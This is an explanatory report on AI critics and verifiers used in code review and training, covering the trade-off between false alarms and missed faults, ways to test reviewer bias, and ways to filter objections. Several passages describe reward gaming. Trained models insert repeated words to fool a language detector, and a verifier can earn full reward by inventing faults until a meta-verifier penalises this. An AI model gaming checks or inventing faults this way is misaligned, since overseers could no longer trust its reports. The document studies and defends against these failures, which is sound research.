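The factor of four would be about right for some critics. In Jin and Chen's experiment, Claude was 3.8 times as likely to flag buggy programs as correct ones in the best setting, but only about 1.5 times as likely in the worst. A reviewer who learned to trust the critic in the best setting would overreact to its flags in the worst.

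A company can also check whether critiques lower ratings unfairly without knowing which answers are faulty. If the reviewer starts with the right average suspicion and weighs both objections and silence correctly, her average stays at 30%, because the frequent small increases from objections offset the rare large decreases from silence. The reviewer who uses a factor of four has an average suspicion of about 59%, even if she interprets silence correctly. So if average ratings fall when a company introduces a critic, either reviewers were too trusting before or they are overreacting now. A company that knows roughly how many of its answers are faulty can tell which is more likely.

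If the reviewer checks an objection and confirms a serious fault, she should lower the rating, however often the critic is wrong about other answers. She should ignore any objection she refutes.

Several objections to one answer can also mislead a reviewer who counts them without noticing that they share a cause. Suppose that each of four objections would multiply the odds that the answer is wrong by 1.5 on its own. If they are independent, together they raise the reviewer's suspicion from 30% to 68%. But if all four come from the same misreading of the question, they should count as one and raise it only to 39%.

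People do make mistakes of this kind, but not always by believing AI too much. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they already knew. Similarly, a reviewer who has noticed a weak paragraph might count it twice when the critic objects to it. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) also found that people checking facts responded too little to AI predictions, though they made less effort when the AI was confident. We can't assume that reviewers will underreact to critiques as well, because written objections, unlike predictions, can be vivid and specific without giving any sign of how often the critic is wrong.

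### Effects on training labels

Unfair ratings can also distort training. Developers usually train a reward model to predict people's ratings, then train the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

Consistent errors are more harmful than random ones. Reviewers' occasional careless mistakes tend to cancel out in a large enough dataset, as Saunders and colleagues point out, but if reviewers always mark down the same kind of good answer, the reward model only learns that bias more precisely from more data. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that critics may remove some human biases but introduce new ones, and that consistent biases in the labels could make training less effective.

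The danger is that critiques will lower some ratings more than others for reasons unrelated to quality. Lowering every rating by the same amount, such as 0.7 points, would do little harm because the answers would stay in the same order and a reward model trained on comparisons would learn the same preferences.

Length is one possible reason. A long answer contains more claims, so a critic has more to object to. Suppose a critic makes one false objection per 150 words, and each one lowers the rating by a quarter of a point on average. A 150-word answer that deserves 5.0 would get 4.75, while a 600-word answer that deserves 5.6 would get 4.6. The reward model would learn to score the worse answer higher, and training would push the main model towards short answers even when a question needs a long one.

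This example is an inference with invented numbers, and the experiments described here did not test it. The effect could be useful if reviewers would otherwise favour long answers too much. Other biases are plausible for the same reason. Specific claims are easier to attack than vague ones, and a critic may mistake an unusual but correct method for an error. A model trained on the resulting ratings might learn to write vague, conventional answers that draw fewer objections.

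Some evidence suggests that models can pick up distorted judgments from AI-written training data. *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026) compares models trained to review papers on datasets with different amounts of AI-written reviews. Models trained on more AI-written reviews gave more middling ratings. Among papers with an official rating of 3, the share that the models rated 5 or 6 rose from 54.7% to 68.5%. These models became too generous to weak papers, so the result doesn't show that false objections would make a reward model too harsh.

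The most convincing test would be to train one model on ratings made with critiques and another on ratings made without them, then compare the two. McAleese and colleagues considered this ideal but too expensive, particularly if they had to repeat it for each balance between missed bugs and false alarms. They assumed instead that helping contractors catch more bugs would lead to better training, which is reasonable but doesn't account for the harm from marking down good answers.

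### A better test

A sound experiment would use answers whose quality is already known and decide at random which objections each reviewer sees. It would need at least these conditions:

| Answer | Objection shown | What the rating reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | None | How reviewers rate good answers unaided |
| Sound | False | How far a false objection lowers the rating |
| Sound | True but trivial | Whether reviewers give nitpicks too much weight |
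| Faulty | None | How reviewers rate bad answers unaided |
| Faulty | True and serious | How far a correct objection improves the rating |
| Faulty | False | Whether reviewers lower the rating for the wrong reason |

The unfair markdown is the average rating of sound answers shown with no objection minus their average rating when shown with a false objection. The experimenter should report it separately from how much critiques lower the ratings of faulty answers, because an overall average could hide either effect.

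The reference rating for each answer's quality must come from people who have not seen the critic's objections. For programs, tests can show whether the code works, but experts still need to agree on how many points to deduct for a particular bug. True and false objections should be similar in length, tone and claimed severity. Different reviewers should see the same answer under different conditions, and no reviewer should see it twice. Saunders and colleagues similarly gave each person texts they had not read before.

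Such a test needs many ratings because the effects may be small. If ratings of similar answers have a standard deviation of 1.3 points, the experiment needs about 300 independent ratings in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting an unfair markdown of 0.3 points. Large randomised experiments on reviewing are feasible, and Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe one in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*. Organisers of a machine-learning conference randomly assigned some reviewers and papers to either a policy that allowed limited help from language models or one that banned it. Average paper scores were almost the same, at 3.32 and 3.31. But the permissive policy did not allow reviewers to ask a model for a paper's weaknesses, and many people in both groups broke the rules, so the result provides little evidence about critics.

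The experiment should also test whether an objection lowers the rating even after the reviewer has rejected it. To do this, it can tell a random half of the reviewers who see the objection, before they give a rating, that experts have checked it and found it false. If their ratings are still lower than those of reviewers who saw no objection, the objection affected them despite the correction. This method is better than comparing reviewers who accepted the objection with those who rejected it, because the second group may know more about the subject or have liked the answer more to begin with.

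Finally, researchers could train two small reward models, one on ratings made with the critic and one on ratings made without it. They could then test both on pairs of answers where the better one is known, including some where it is also the longer one. This would cost much less than training two complete assistants, and would show directly whether ratings made with the critic had led the reward model to prefer worse answers.

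## Deciding how many false alarms to tolerate

A critic can avoid false alarms entirely by staying silent, but then it catches nothing. OpenAI's rule for its own code reviewer is to compare what each objection is likely to save with what it is likely to cost. As Trębacz and colleagues describe it, an objection is worth showing if:

P(correct) × cost saved > cost of checking + P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

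### The break-even probability

Let *p* be the probability that the objection is correct, *S* the cost that a correct objection saves, *V* the cost of checking it and *F* the cost of a false alarm. The reviewer pays *V* whether or not the objection is correct, so *F* covers only additional harm, such as an unnecessary edit. Costs and benefits are equal when:

*pS* = *V* + (1 − *p*)*F*

Solving for *p* gives the break-even probability:

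*p* = (*V* + *F*) / (*S* + *F*)

An objection can be worth showing even if it is probably wrong. Suppose that a correct objection saves 60 minutes of later work, checking any objection takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10. The break-even probability that an objection is correct is then 15/70, or 21%. At that rate, 3 of every 14 objections are correct. They save 180 minutes, which equals the 70 minutes spent checking all 14 plus the 110 minutes lost to the 11 false alarms.

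The result changes a great deal with the seriousness of the fault and the time it takes to check. All the costs in this table are invented:

| Suspected fault | Saved if correct (*S*) | Checking (*V*) | False alarm (*F*) | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typo in private notes | 2 min | 5 min | 10 min | Never worth showing |
| Minor fault | 10 min | 5 min | 10 min | 75% |
| Ordinary bug | 60 min | 5 min | 10 min | 21% |
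| Ordinary bug, slow to check | 60 min | 25 min | 10 min | 50% |
| Severe fault | 40 hours | 5 min | 10 min | 0.6% |
| Severe fault, very slow to check | 40 hours | 60 min | 10 min | 2.9% |

If checking an objection would be more trouble than leaving the fault in place, the objection isn't worth showing, even when it is certainly correct. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in a comment in someone's personal research notebook.

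Some objections can take an hour to check. In a talk about OpenAI's reviewer, Trębacz said that she had several times thought a comment on her own code was wrong, then investigated for about an hour before finding that it was right. If *V* is 60 minutes, an objection about an ordinary bug would never be worth more than the time spent checking it.

The effort of checking also depends on when the objection arrives. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* describes a bug-finding program that at first checked the company's Android code overnight. Its developers thought fewer than 20% of its reports were false, yet engineers fixed almost none of the 20 to 30 issues assigned to them. When the program commented on changes during code review instead, engineers fixed over 70% of the issues. They explained that the overnight reports had made them set aside one problem to understand another, and often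 didn't concern their current work.

*S* should count only what the objection itself saves. If the reviewer would have noticed the fault half the time anyway, a correct objection about the ordinary bug saves 30 minutes on average, and the break-even probability rises from 21% to 38%.

The time lost to a false alarm, *F*, is the hardest quantity to estimate, because a false alarm may also make reviewers less attentive to later objections. Suppose that every two false alarms cause the reviewer to overlook one correct objection worth 60 minutes. This adds 30 minutes to *F* and raises the break-even probability to 45% for the ordinary bug, but only to 1.8% for the severe fault. If the overlooked objections also concern severe faults, however, each false alarm adds another 20 hours, and the break-even probability is 34%. The severity of a fault therefore doesn't by itself justify showing reviewers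 every faint suspicion of it. The studies of alarms described earlier found effects on attention ranging from a marked slowdown to none, so a company would have to measure this effect with its own reviewers.

### Applying the rule to single objections

The break-even probability applies to each objection, not to a critic's average precision. Suppose a critic makes 100 objections about ordinary bugs. Fifty have a 90% chance of being correct, thirty have a 50% chance and twenty have a 10% chance. The critic's precision is 62%, far above the break-even 21%, but the twenty objections with a 10% chance take up 280 minutes and save only 120. Dropping them raises precision to 75%.

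To do this, the critic or a second model has to identify which objections are doubtful. *CRJudgeBench* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could distinguish correct code-review comments from plausible but incorrect ones. The models could search the code for evidence. GLM-5.3, the most accurate general-purpose model tested, accepted 98.7% of the correct comments but detected only 20.8% of the incorrect ones.

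These rates imply that 69% of the comments GLM-5.3 accepted were correct, compared with 64% of all the comments in the test, so its approval was only weak evidence that a comment was correct. But only about 10% of the comments it rejected were correct, so a company with a threshold of 21% could reasonably hide those. A smaller model that Pan and colleagues trained for the task detected 37.7% of the incorrect comments and accepted as many correct ones as GLM-5.3 did. The researchers created most of the incorrect comments in the full dataset by altering correct ones, for example by reversing a statement or attaching it to the wrong piece of code. Mistakes that critics make on their own may be easier or harder to detect.

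### The case for precision

A critic that finds more faults can still show reviewers fewer of them if its false alarms make people ignore many of its objections. Trębacz and colleagues argue that people will bypass a tool that is slow, noisy or cumbersome, and they accepted modestly lower recall in OpenAI's deployed reviewer to make its comments more reliable. Suppose one critic finds 50% of serious faults and reviewers read 90% of its objections, while another finds 80% but reviewers read only half. Reviewers would see 45% of the faults with the first critic and 40% with the second, before counting the time wasted on false alarms.

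Google reached a similar policy with older tools that check code against fixed rules. According to *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, the company removed one from code review in 2011, partly because false alarms had made developers lose confidence in it. Google later required that checks shown during code review produce less than 10% "effective false positives", meaning warnings that lead to no positive action by the developer. It allowed none for checks that stop a program from being built. The definition includes correct warnings that developers misunderstand, so the rate reflects usefulness as well as accuracy.

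Google's 10% limit looks strict beside a break-even probability of 21%. Applying it to each individual warning about an ordinary bug would make sense only if a false alarm wasted about eight hours. But the limit applies to each check's average, and many checks concern small matters. For a fault that wastes 10 minutes, a false alarm would have to waste only 40 minutes to justify requiring 90% certainty.

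Research on alarms gives some theoretical support for precision. *Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) showed, according to Wickens and Colcombe, that a person with an automated alarm may do better than a person alone only when the alarm has a fairly low false-alarm rate. In Wickens and Colcombe's own work, however, pilots judged conflicts more accurately with the more sensitive of two alerts. Google's and OpenAI's experience is relevant to AI critics, but neither company describes an experiment that varied only the number of false alarms.

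### The case for recall

When missing a fault would have very serious consequences, catching one can justify many wasted checks. For the severe fault in the table, one correct objection saves as much time as about 160 false ones waste. Facebook's engineers adjusted their tools this way, tolerating more false alarms for possible crashes than for style, and still more for threats to security or privacy.

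*Multi-Agent Code Verification via Information Theory* (2025) describes a strict code checker that wrongly flagged half of the correct programs in its test. Of the 14 false alarms, 6 concerned missing exception handling (code that deals with unexpected errors), 4 concerned unusual inputs, and 3 treated a standard Python module as dangerous. Such complaints may be worth raising in hospital software even if they are nitpicks in a small script. Looser rules cut the false alarm rate to 20%, but the checker then caught only 42% of the faulty programs.

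The calculation of 160 false alarms holds only if the last one does no more harm than the first. Few people would read the 161st objection as carefully as the first if the previous 160 had been false. One solution is to send doubtful warnings to people whose job is to investigate them. Facebook sent security warnings about new code to an on-call security engineer, who could decide whether to raise them with the programmer. This keeps recall high without making every programmer check every warning, though the security engineer's attention is limited too.

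Users may want both policies at once. In *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (2025), researchers interviewed experienced code reviewers at a large technology company. Developers said catching critical bugs was the top priority, but one view was that "even one false positive can erode trust". The rule partly reconciles these demands by setting a low threshold for critical bugs and a high one for everything else. Trębacz and colleagues also let developers choose how cautious the reviewer is for each project.

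### Critics used in training

Trębacz and colleagues recommend the opposite balance for automated checks that train a model to write code. They want these checks to catch as many mistakes as possible, even if that makes them over-sensitive. No person has to read the objections, so checking takes little effort and nobody loses patience. The checks can also use extra information about the task, whereas a deployed reviewer often has to guess what the programmer intended.

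OpenAI therefore treats the two kinds of reviewer as separate systems. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model trained to satisfy an over-sensitive check may learn to write overly cautious or stylised code, which makes later review harder.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested how an automated verifier's mistakes affect training. They trained two small language models on arithmetic problems and deliberately made the verifier wrong in consistent ways. (Their "false negative" is a correct answer that the verifier rejects, which corresponds to a critic's false alarm.)

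When the verifier rejected correct answers written in a common mathematical format, the models learned more slowly but ended up about as accurate as with a perfect verifier. Accepting wrong answers did more damage. A verifier that accepted answers close to the right number stopped the models from improving beyond a certain point. When the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "python", accuracy fell almost to zero.

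This supports tolerating false alarms in automated training, but the false alarms had side effects. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer written in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other learned to insert repeated words that fooled the language detector. Both became better at arithmetic, but a company would not want a model that answers in either of these ways. Egashira and colleagues also point out that a model learns nothing about a subject if the verifier rejects every answer in it.

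Other experiments don't settle how much precision a training check needs. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a model to write Python while randomly reversing some of its test results. Reversing all the results for 20% of the groups of answers lowered its average score by less than one percentage point, although the uncertainty range included a loss of almost three. They also varied wrong rejections and wrong acceptances separately, but this could not show which was worse, because either kind of error alone gave every answer in a group the same score and the model had nothing to learn from comparing them.

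Precision matters more if the training method relies on the critic's rejections being correct. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes treating a verifier's rejections as trustworthy and its approvals as unconfirmed. An over-sensitive critic would suit that method poorly, because the method would treat its false alarms as reliable examples of bad answers.

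### Human labelling falls between the two

When people use a critic to rate answers for training, they have to read its objections, so false alarms take time and may make them less attentive. Any mistakes they then make enter the training data. But a careful reviewer can reject false objections before they affect the label, which an automated training check can't do.

The rule can be adapted to this case by measuring cost in wrong labels instead of minutes. Let *g* be the share of correct objections that put right a label that would otherwise be wrong. Let *h* be the share of false objections that spoil a label that would otherwise be right. If both kinds of wrong label do equal harm, and checking time is negligible, then:

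*p* = *h* / (*g* + *h*)

If 40% of correct objections fix a label (*g*), 20% of false ones spoil one (*h*), and both kinds of error do equal harm, the break-even probability is 33%. If approving a bad answer does twice as much harm as marking down a good one, it falls to 20%. If the harms are equal but reviewers accept false objections so readily that *h* is 60%, it rises to 60%. A company can measure *g* and *h* by planting errors and comparing reviewers who see objections with a group that sees none.

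The harm done by each wrong label is much less clear. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, found that corrupting between a sixth and a third of the labels halved a reward model's signal. But the model's score on the standard accuracy test barely changed, so a company relying on that test might not notice the damage. When half the labels were corrupt, using the reward model to choose the best of several answers was no better than choosing at random. False objections could do more harm than this if they consistently penalise the same kind of good answer.

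McAleese and colleagues didn't know which balance between missed bugs and false alarms would produce the best training data. They found it too expensive to test each setting with human reviewers, and no later study appears to have done so. The closest experiments, by Egashira's and Plesner's teams, used automated verifiers, so they don't show which false objections a person would have rejected. A company could start with the cheaper comparison of small reward models described earlier, using a cautious critic for one set of ratings and a more sensitive critic for another.

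### Costs that the rule leaves out

The rule applies to one objection at a time, but objections often depend on each other. If an objection about the ordinary bug has a 30% chance of being correct, showing it saves 6 minutes on average. If the critic describes the same suspected bug again in different words, the second objection saves nothing and takes another 12 minutes of the reviewer's time if they don't recognise the repetition. Showing both then loses 6 minutes on average, even though each objection passes the test by itself. The critic should therefore merge objections with a common cause before applying the rule.

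The rule also assumes that the reviewer checks each objection and reaches the right conclusion. A reader commenting on LWN (2026), a Linux news site, questions this assumption for Sashiko, an AI reviewer of Linux kernel code. The reader points out that false alarms are safe only if developers do nothing in response. A critic that catches half of the existing bugs makes the code worse if its other comments lead developers to introduce twice as many new ones.

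A reviewer who accepts every objection unread spends no time checking, but each false objection does its full damage. If acting on a false objection wastes 60 minutes, as much time as a correct one saves, the break-even probability is 50% instead of 21%. If the reviewer ignores every objection, none is worth showing.

Finally, the person who decides to forward an objection may not be the one who has to check it. In Google's code review system, a reviewer could click a button to ask the author to fix an automated warning, and reviewers usually withheld approval until the author had dealt with every comment. Suppose that forwarding an objection takes the reviewer 1 minute, and that the author needs 30 minutes to check it and loses another 10 if it is false. If a correct objection saves 60 minutes, it is worth forwarding at about a 2% chance of being correct when only the reviewer's time is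 counted, but it needs about a 59% chance when the author's time is included.

Another LWN reader makes the same complaint about bogus reports from any tool, however sophisticated, because the recipient still has to work through them. Google gave both authors and reviewers a "Not useful" button. If too many people clicked it for a particular check, Google disabled the check until its developers had improved it.

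## Setting precision and recall when critiques are generated

Once a company has decided how many false alarms to tolerate, it needs to make the critic produce about that many. Training a separate critic for each setting would be slow and expensive. McAleese and colleagues found a way to adjust the balance between precision and recall each time CriticGPT wrote a critique, without retraining it.

### Force Sampling Beam Search

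Their method, Force Sampling Beam Search, generates many candidate critiques of an answer and picks one. It relies on a reward model that the researchers had trained to predict how highly contractors would rate a critique overall. CriticGPT's critiques consist of highlights, which are passages quoted from the answer, each with a comment on what is wrong with it. The search has five steps:

1. Insert the marker that opens a quotation, so that the critic has to quote something from the answer. Let the critic continue from there four times, which gives four critiques.
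2. Score the four critiques with the reward model and keep the best two.
3. Reopen each of these two by removing its end marker, along with its last paragraph if that contains no highlight. Insert the quotation marker again and generate four continuations of each, which gives eight longer critiques.
4. Keep the best two again, and continue until there have been four rounds.
5. Compare the candidates from all the rounds and choose the one with the highest total:

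total = reward score + length modifier × number of highlights

The first round produces 4 candidates and the other three produce 8 each. The final critique is chosen from all 28, so a short one from the first round can still be selected.

The length modifier sets the balance between precision and recall. Here is an invented example with three candidates, with the winner for each modifier in bold:

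| Highlights | Reward score | Total with modifier 0 | Total with modifier 0.2 | Total with modifier 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | **2.0** | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 1.7 | **2.5** | 3.7 |
| 6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.1 | **3.9** |

The modifier is the amount of reward score the company will give up for one more highlight. Going from two highlights to four lowers the reward score by 0.15 per added highlight, so the search picks the critique with four once the modifier is above 0.15. Going from four to six lowers it by 0.4 per added highlight, so the search picks the longest critique once the modifier is above 0.4. The modifier is the same for a typo as for a security hole, whereas the break-even probability in the previous section depends heavily on how serious the fault is. The seriousness of a fault can affect the search only if it affects the reward score.

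McAleese and colleagues tried four modifiers, which produced critiques averaging 2, 3, 4 and 5 highlights. They tested them on programs with natural bugs, using the contractors' ratings described earlier. Critiques with more highlights were more comprehensive, but also more likely to contain a spurious claim. A company could therefore choose a point on this tradeoff when it starts collecting ratings, and move to another later.

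The researchers also ran the search with ChatGPT instead of CriticGPT, using the same reward model. ChatGPT's critiques became more comprehensive but averaged between 4 and 7 highlights and never reached high precision. The search can only select from the critiques a model writes, so it needs a model that writes some short, accurate ones.

### Weaknesses of the search

Every candidate begins with a forced quotation, so the search can't return an empty critique, even for a perfect answer. The curve doesn't show this problem because every program tested had a bug.

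Forcing a critic to object probably also makes false objections more likely. Jin and Chen found that even asking for an explanation and a fix can have this effect. When GPT-4o only had to say whether a program met its requirement, it rejected 26% of the correct solutions in one set of problems. When the prompt also asked it to explain and repair any failure, it rejected 73%. With the longer prompt, GPT-4o caught 4 more buggy programs but raised 77 more false alarms. The effect was smaller for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which rejected 26% with the short prompt and 36% with the longer one on the same problems. Both models could still approve the code, and had to explain and repair it only if they rejected it, whereas a critic that has to quote a passage and comment on it has less freedom.

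The reward model may also give high scores to false objections that sound convincing. It learned from contractors' ratings, and McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that style affects such ratings and that contractors may struggle to check obscure claims. If contractors tend to believe a certain kind of false objection, the reward model will learn to score it highly. A search through 28 candidates is then more likely to find such an objection than a single attempt. Changing the length modifier wouldn't solve this, because it affects how many objections the critique contains, not how well the reward model detects false ones.

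One published example shows how hard such objections can be to judge. CriticGPT's comments on a short encryption program included warnings that the name of an imported library could clash with that of an outdated, insecure one, and that the program discarded a tag needed to verify that nobody had altered the message. Both warnings sound like something a security expert would say, but McAleese and colleagues report that at least one of the comments is a hallucinated bug, without saying which.

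Still, the reward score seems to carry some information about accuracy. When the researchers prioritized answers whose critiques scored high, they were more likely to find a real problem and less likely to find a hallucinated one. This suggests a simple remedy for forced objections, which is to show the reviewer no critique if even the best candidate scores below a threshold. The company would need sound answers as well as faulty ones to choose that threshold.

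### Instructions, tools and inference budget

Maja Trębacz, who proposed the search for CriticGPT, later worked on the code reviewer that OpenAI runs on its own pull requests. The reviewer can leave a pull request without comments, and it comments on only 36% of those written entirely by Codex. Trębacz and colleagues set its threshold with written instructions, ranging from reporting only the most critical and certain faults to sharing as many findings as possible. Like the length modifier, these instructions trade recall against precision without retraining. They are also easier to adapt, since a team can ask for every suspected security flaw but no comments on style.

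Instructions like these rely on the critic to judge how serious and how certain a fault is, which it may do poorly. CriticGPT sometimes overstated the severity of minor issues. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) had models from Google and OpenAI review 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts. Claude Opus 4.6 had written these texts, which contained 150 planted errors. Showing only the findings that the reviewers marked as major or critical would have removed 45% of the false alarms, but also 30% of the correct findings. Some of the false alarms may have been real faults, because Song counted any finding that didn't match a planted error as false.

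Giving a critic better evidence can improve both precision and recall. When Trębacz and colleagues showed GPT-5 only the changed lines, it found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. When they gave it access to the whole repository and let it run code, it caught more critical issues with fewer false alarms. A critic that sees only the changed lines may object that a value is never checked when code in another file checks it. If it can open that file or run the program, it can drop the objection before anyone sees it. Training the model specifically for code review improved the results further.

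More computation at the time of review may help too. Trębacz and colleagues varied the reviewer's inference budget, which is how much text it can generate during a review. A small budget was enough to find a large share of the serious issues that people had already confirmed. They report that a larger budget mostly reduced false alarms and brought the reviewer's confidence closer to its accuracy. The claim about false alarms is plausible, but they give no figures for it, and their graphs show only the share of known issues found. Cutting the budget also hurt reviews of model-written code more than reviews of human-written code, so a company that reviews mostly AI answers should be careful about cutting it.

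### Filtering objections one by one

A second model can check each objection before the reviewer sees it. To judge such a filter, we need to know what share of false alarms and what share of good objections it removes. *ConceptRM* (Yu, Zhang et al., 2026) measured both for comments by AI code reviewers.

The researchers started with about 75,000 comments that developers at a large internet company had accepted, rejected or ignored. Because such feedback is unreliable, they trained six models on different mixtures of it, used a small set of expert labels to find the best combination of models, and had that combination relabel all the comments. They then trained the final filter on the new labels. The strict version counted a comment as bad only if every model in the combination agreed, while the other version required only a majority.

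They tested the filters on 1,000 AI comments about open-source projects. Senior engineers had judged half of these comments good and half bad, with trivial comments counting as bad. The last two columns follow from the first two:

| Filter | Bad comments removed | Good comments lost | Share of remaining comments that were good | Share of removed comments that were good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptRM, strict | 42% | 10% | 61% | 18% |
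| ConceptRM, majority | 57% | 18% | 65% | 24% |
| Same model trained on the original feedback | 78% | 39% | 73% | 33% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet with a prompt | 71% | 46% | 65% | 40% |

The comments kept by the majority version and by Claude were equally precise, but the majority version kept 82% of the good comments and Claude kept 54%. Claude may have done worse partly because it was only given a prompt, while the trained filters had learned from the company's own feedback which comments its developers found useful.

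The last column shows whether the removed comments were worth hiding. For the ordinary bug in the previous section, a comment was worth showing if it had at least a 21% chance of being correct. By that standard, only the strict version helped, because just 18% of the comments it removed were good. The other filters did more harm than good. But half of the comments in this test were good, and filters are more useful for noisier critics. If only 20% had been good, only 7% of the comments that the majority version removed would have been good, and hiding them would have been worthwhile.

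Extra reasoning did not clearly improve filtering. Yu and colleagues tested the model Qwen3-30B without any special training. It removed 33% of the bad comments when it decided directly and 27% when it reasoned first, and it lost about as many good comments either way (13% and 12%).

Making a filter more precise can cost as many real faults as it removes false alarms. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) gives the precision and recall of three filters on 848 suspected vulnerabilities in add-ons for AI agents. From these figures we can work out what each filter would keep for every 100 real vulnerabilities:

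| Filter | Precision | Real vulnerabilities kept | False alarms kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 41.9% | 99.7 | 138 |
| Language model that saw the nearby lines | 60.0% | 90.5 | 60 |
| Language model that saw the whole function | 66.5% | 63.5 | 32 |

Replacing the fixed rules with the model given nearby lines removes 78 false alarms and loses 9 real vulnerabilities. Giving the model the whole function removes another 28 false alarms but loses another 27 real vulnerabilities, which is a bad trade for security flaws. So more context doesn't always help, at least when the model can't run the code. The researchers decided that none of these filters could replace manual review, and checked every case by hand. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, a 2026 study of warnings in industry, also found that people still had to do some of the checking, because the best filter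 was right about 93% to 94% of warnings but its recall was below the 90% that the company expected.

In *Refute-or-Promote*, Agarwal told agents to disprove suspected security flaws instead of just rating them. For each suspected flaw, one agent argued that it was real while two others tried to refute it. Those two saw only the claim, so the first agent's argument could not sway them. Flaws that survived went to a larger panel, then to a practical test, and finally to a model from a different family.

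The process rejected about 79% of roughly 171 suspected flaws, including 25 of 30 in the two projects that used the final version of the procedure. Agarwal didn't measure how many of the rejected flaws were real, so we can't treat 79% as the share of false alarms removed. At least one was real, a flaw in the lcms2 software library that the agents unanimously rejected on the grounds that an attack would need a file of at least 174 MB. Another agent later found that 4.8 KB was enough, and Agarwal overrode the decision. Agarwal also ran the project alone and didn't test the stages separately, so we don't know which were useful.

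### Training a critic not to invent faults

A company can also use a second model during training, so that the critic learns to make fewer false objections in the first place. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, did this with a verifier for mathematical proofs. The verifier lists the faults in a proof and gives it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. At first, its reward depended only on how close this score was to an expert's:

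reward = 1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

A verifier could therefore earn the full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score and inventing the fault. To prevent this, the researchers trained a meta-verifier, a model that checks whether the listed faults exist and justify the score. It gives the list a rating of 0 if all the faults are invented, 0.5 if some are, and normally 1 if none are. The researchers then multiplied the verifier's reward by this rating. If the meta-verifier judges correctly, the rewards for a proof that deserves 0.5 are:

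| Verifier's response | Score it gives | Original reward | Reward with meta-verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the real fault | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Names the real fault and an invented one | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Names only an invented fault | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Finds nothing | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Inventing a fault earned twice as much as finding none under the original reward, but earns nothing with the meta-verifier. However, the meta-verifier does not penalise missed faults. It is instructed to accept an analysis that finds no faults, even if the proof has obvious errors, so only the score discourages the verifier from reporting no faults.

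The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed just as accurate. The meta-verifier gave these ratings too, so part of the gain may come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier accepts. Shao and colleagues do not report how many invented faults disappeared or how many real ones the verifier stopped mentioning.

### Pooling several critiques

A critic may overlook a subtle fault in one attempt and find it in another, so a company might generate many critiques of each answer and pool their objections. But false alarms accumulate as well. If each critique of a sound answer independently has a 5% chance of containing a false alarm, the chance that 20 critiques contain at least one is:

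1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

Suppose also that each critique has a 10% chance of finding a certain subtle fault, and that a filter then checks each objection separately:

| Method | Chance of catching the fault | Chance of flagging a sound answer |
|---|---|---|
| One critique | 10% | 5% |
| 20 critiques, no filter | 88% | 64% |
| 20 critiques, filter as good as strict ConceptRM | 85% | 44% |
| 20 critiques, filter that removes 90% of false alarms and loses 10% of true objections | 85% | 10% |

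With one critique, the faulty answer is twice as likely to be flagged as a sound one. With 20 critiques and no filter, it is only 1.4 times as likely, so pooling catches more faults but makes each flag less informative. With the best filter in the table, the faulty answer is about nine times as likely to be flagged. Pooling 20 critiques therefore requires a much better filter than using one.

Real critiques are not independent. If all 20 made exactly the same mistakes, the chance of flagging a sound answer would stay at 5%, but the extra critiques wouldn't find any more faults. In Song's experiment, two reviews by the same model shared 52% to 62% of their findings, while reviews by different models shared 37% to 46%. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 57% of the planted errors, compared with 43% for two reviews by Claude. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better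 than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from adding a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. A different model can also add its own false alarms, which in Song's data included claims that real tools or features did not exist.

*Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of pooling checks. The system checks a whole proof, then its halves, then its quarters, and rejects the proof as soon as any check finds an error. On 1,000 solutions to olympiad problems, a single check by GPT-5-mini wrongly rejected 8% of correct proofs, and pooling up to seven checks raised this to 15%. Seven independent checks with the same false-alarm rate would have rejected about 45%. Pooling also raised the share of flawed proofs caught from about 66% (calculated from the reported F1 score) to 82%.

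Many of the apparent false alarms turned out to be real errors that the people who labelled the proofs had missed. Huang and colleagues examined some of them by hand:

| Model | Cases examined | Serious error in the proof | Minor error | Invented error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 20 | 1 | 1 | 18 |

The researchers judged their own system and may have been generous, but the difference between the models is large. Pooling critiques without filtering them may be acceptable with a strong critic, but with a weak one it will mostly add invented faults.

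Taking a majority vote among the critiques would suppress most false alarms, but also most discoveries. If each critique has a 10% chance of finding a fault, a majority of 20 critiques would find it less than once in a million attempts. Huang and colleagues found that majority voting barely changed their results. Shao and colleagues instead run the meta-verifier several times on each analysis that reports a fault and take a majority vote among those checks, so a fault that only one analysis mentions can survive. They then label a proof as flawed only if enough of the analyses that gave it the lowest score survive, and as correct if no reported fault does. They discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts.

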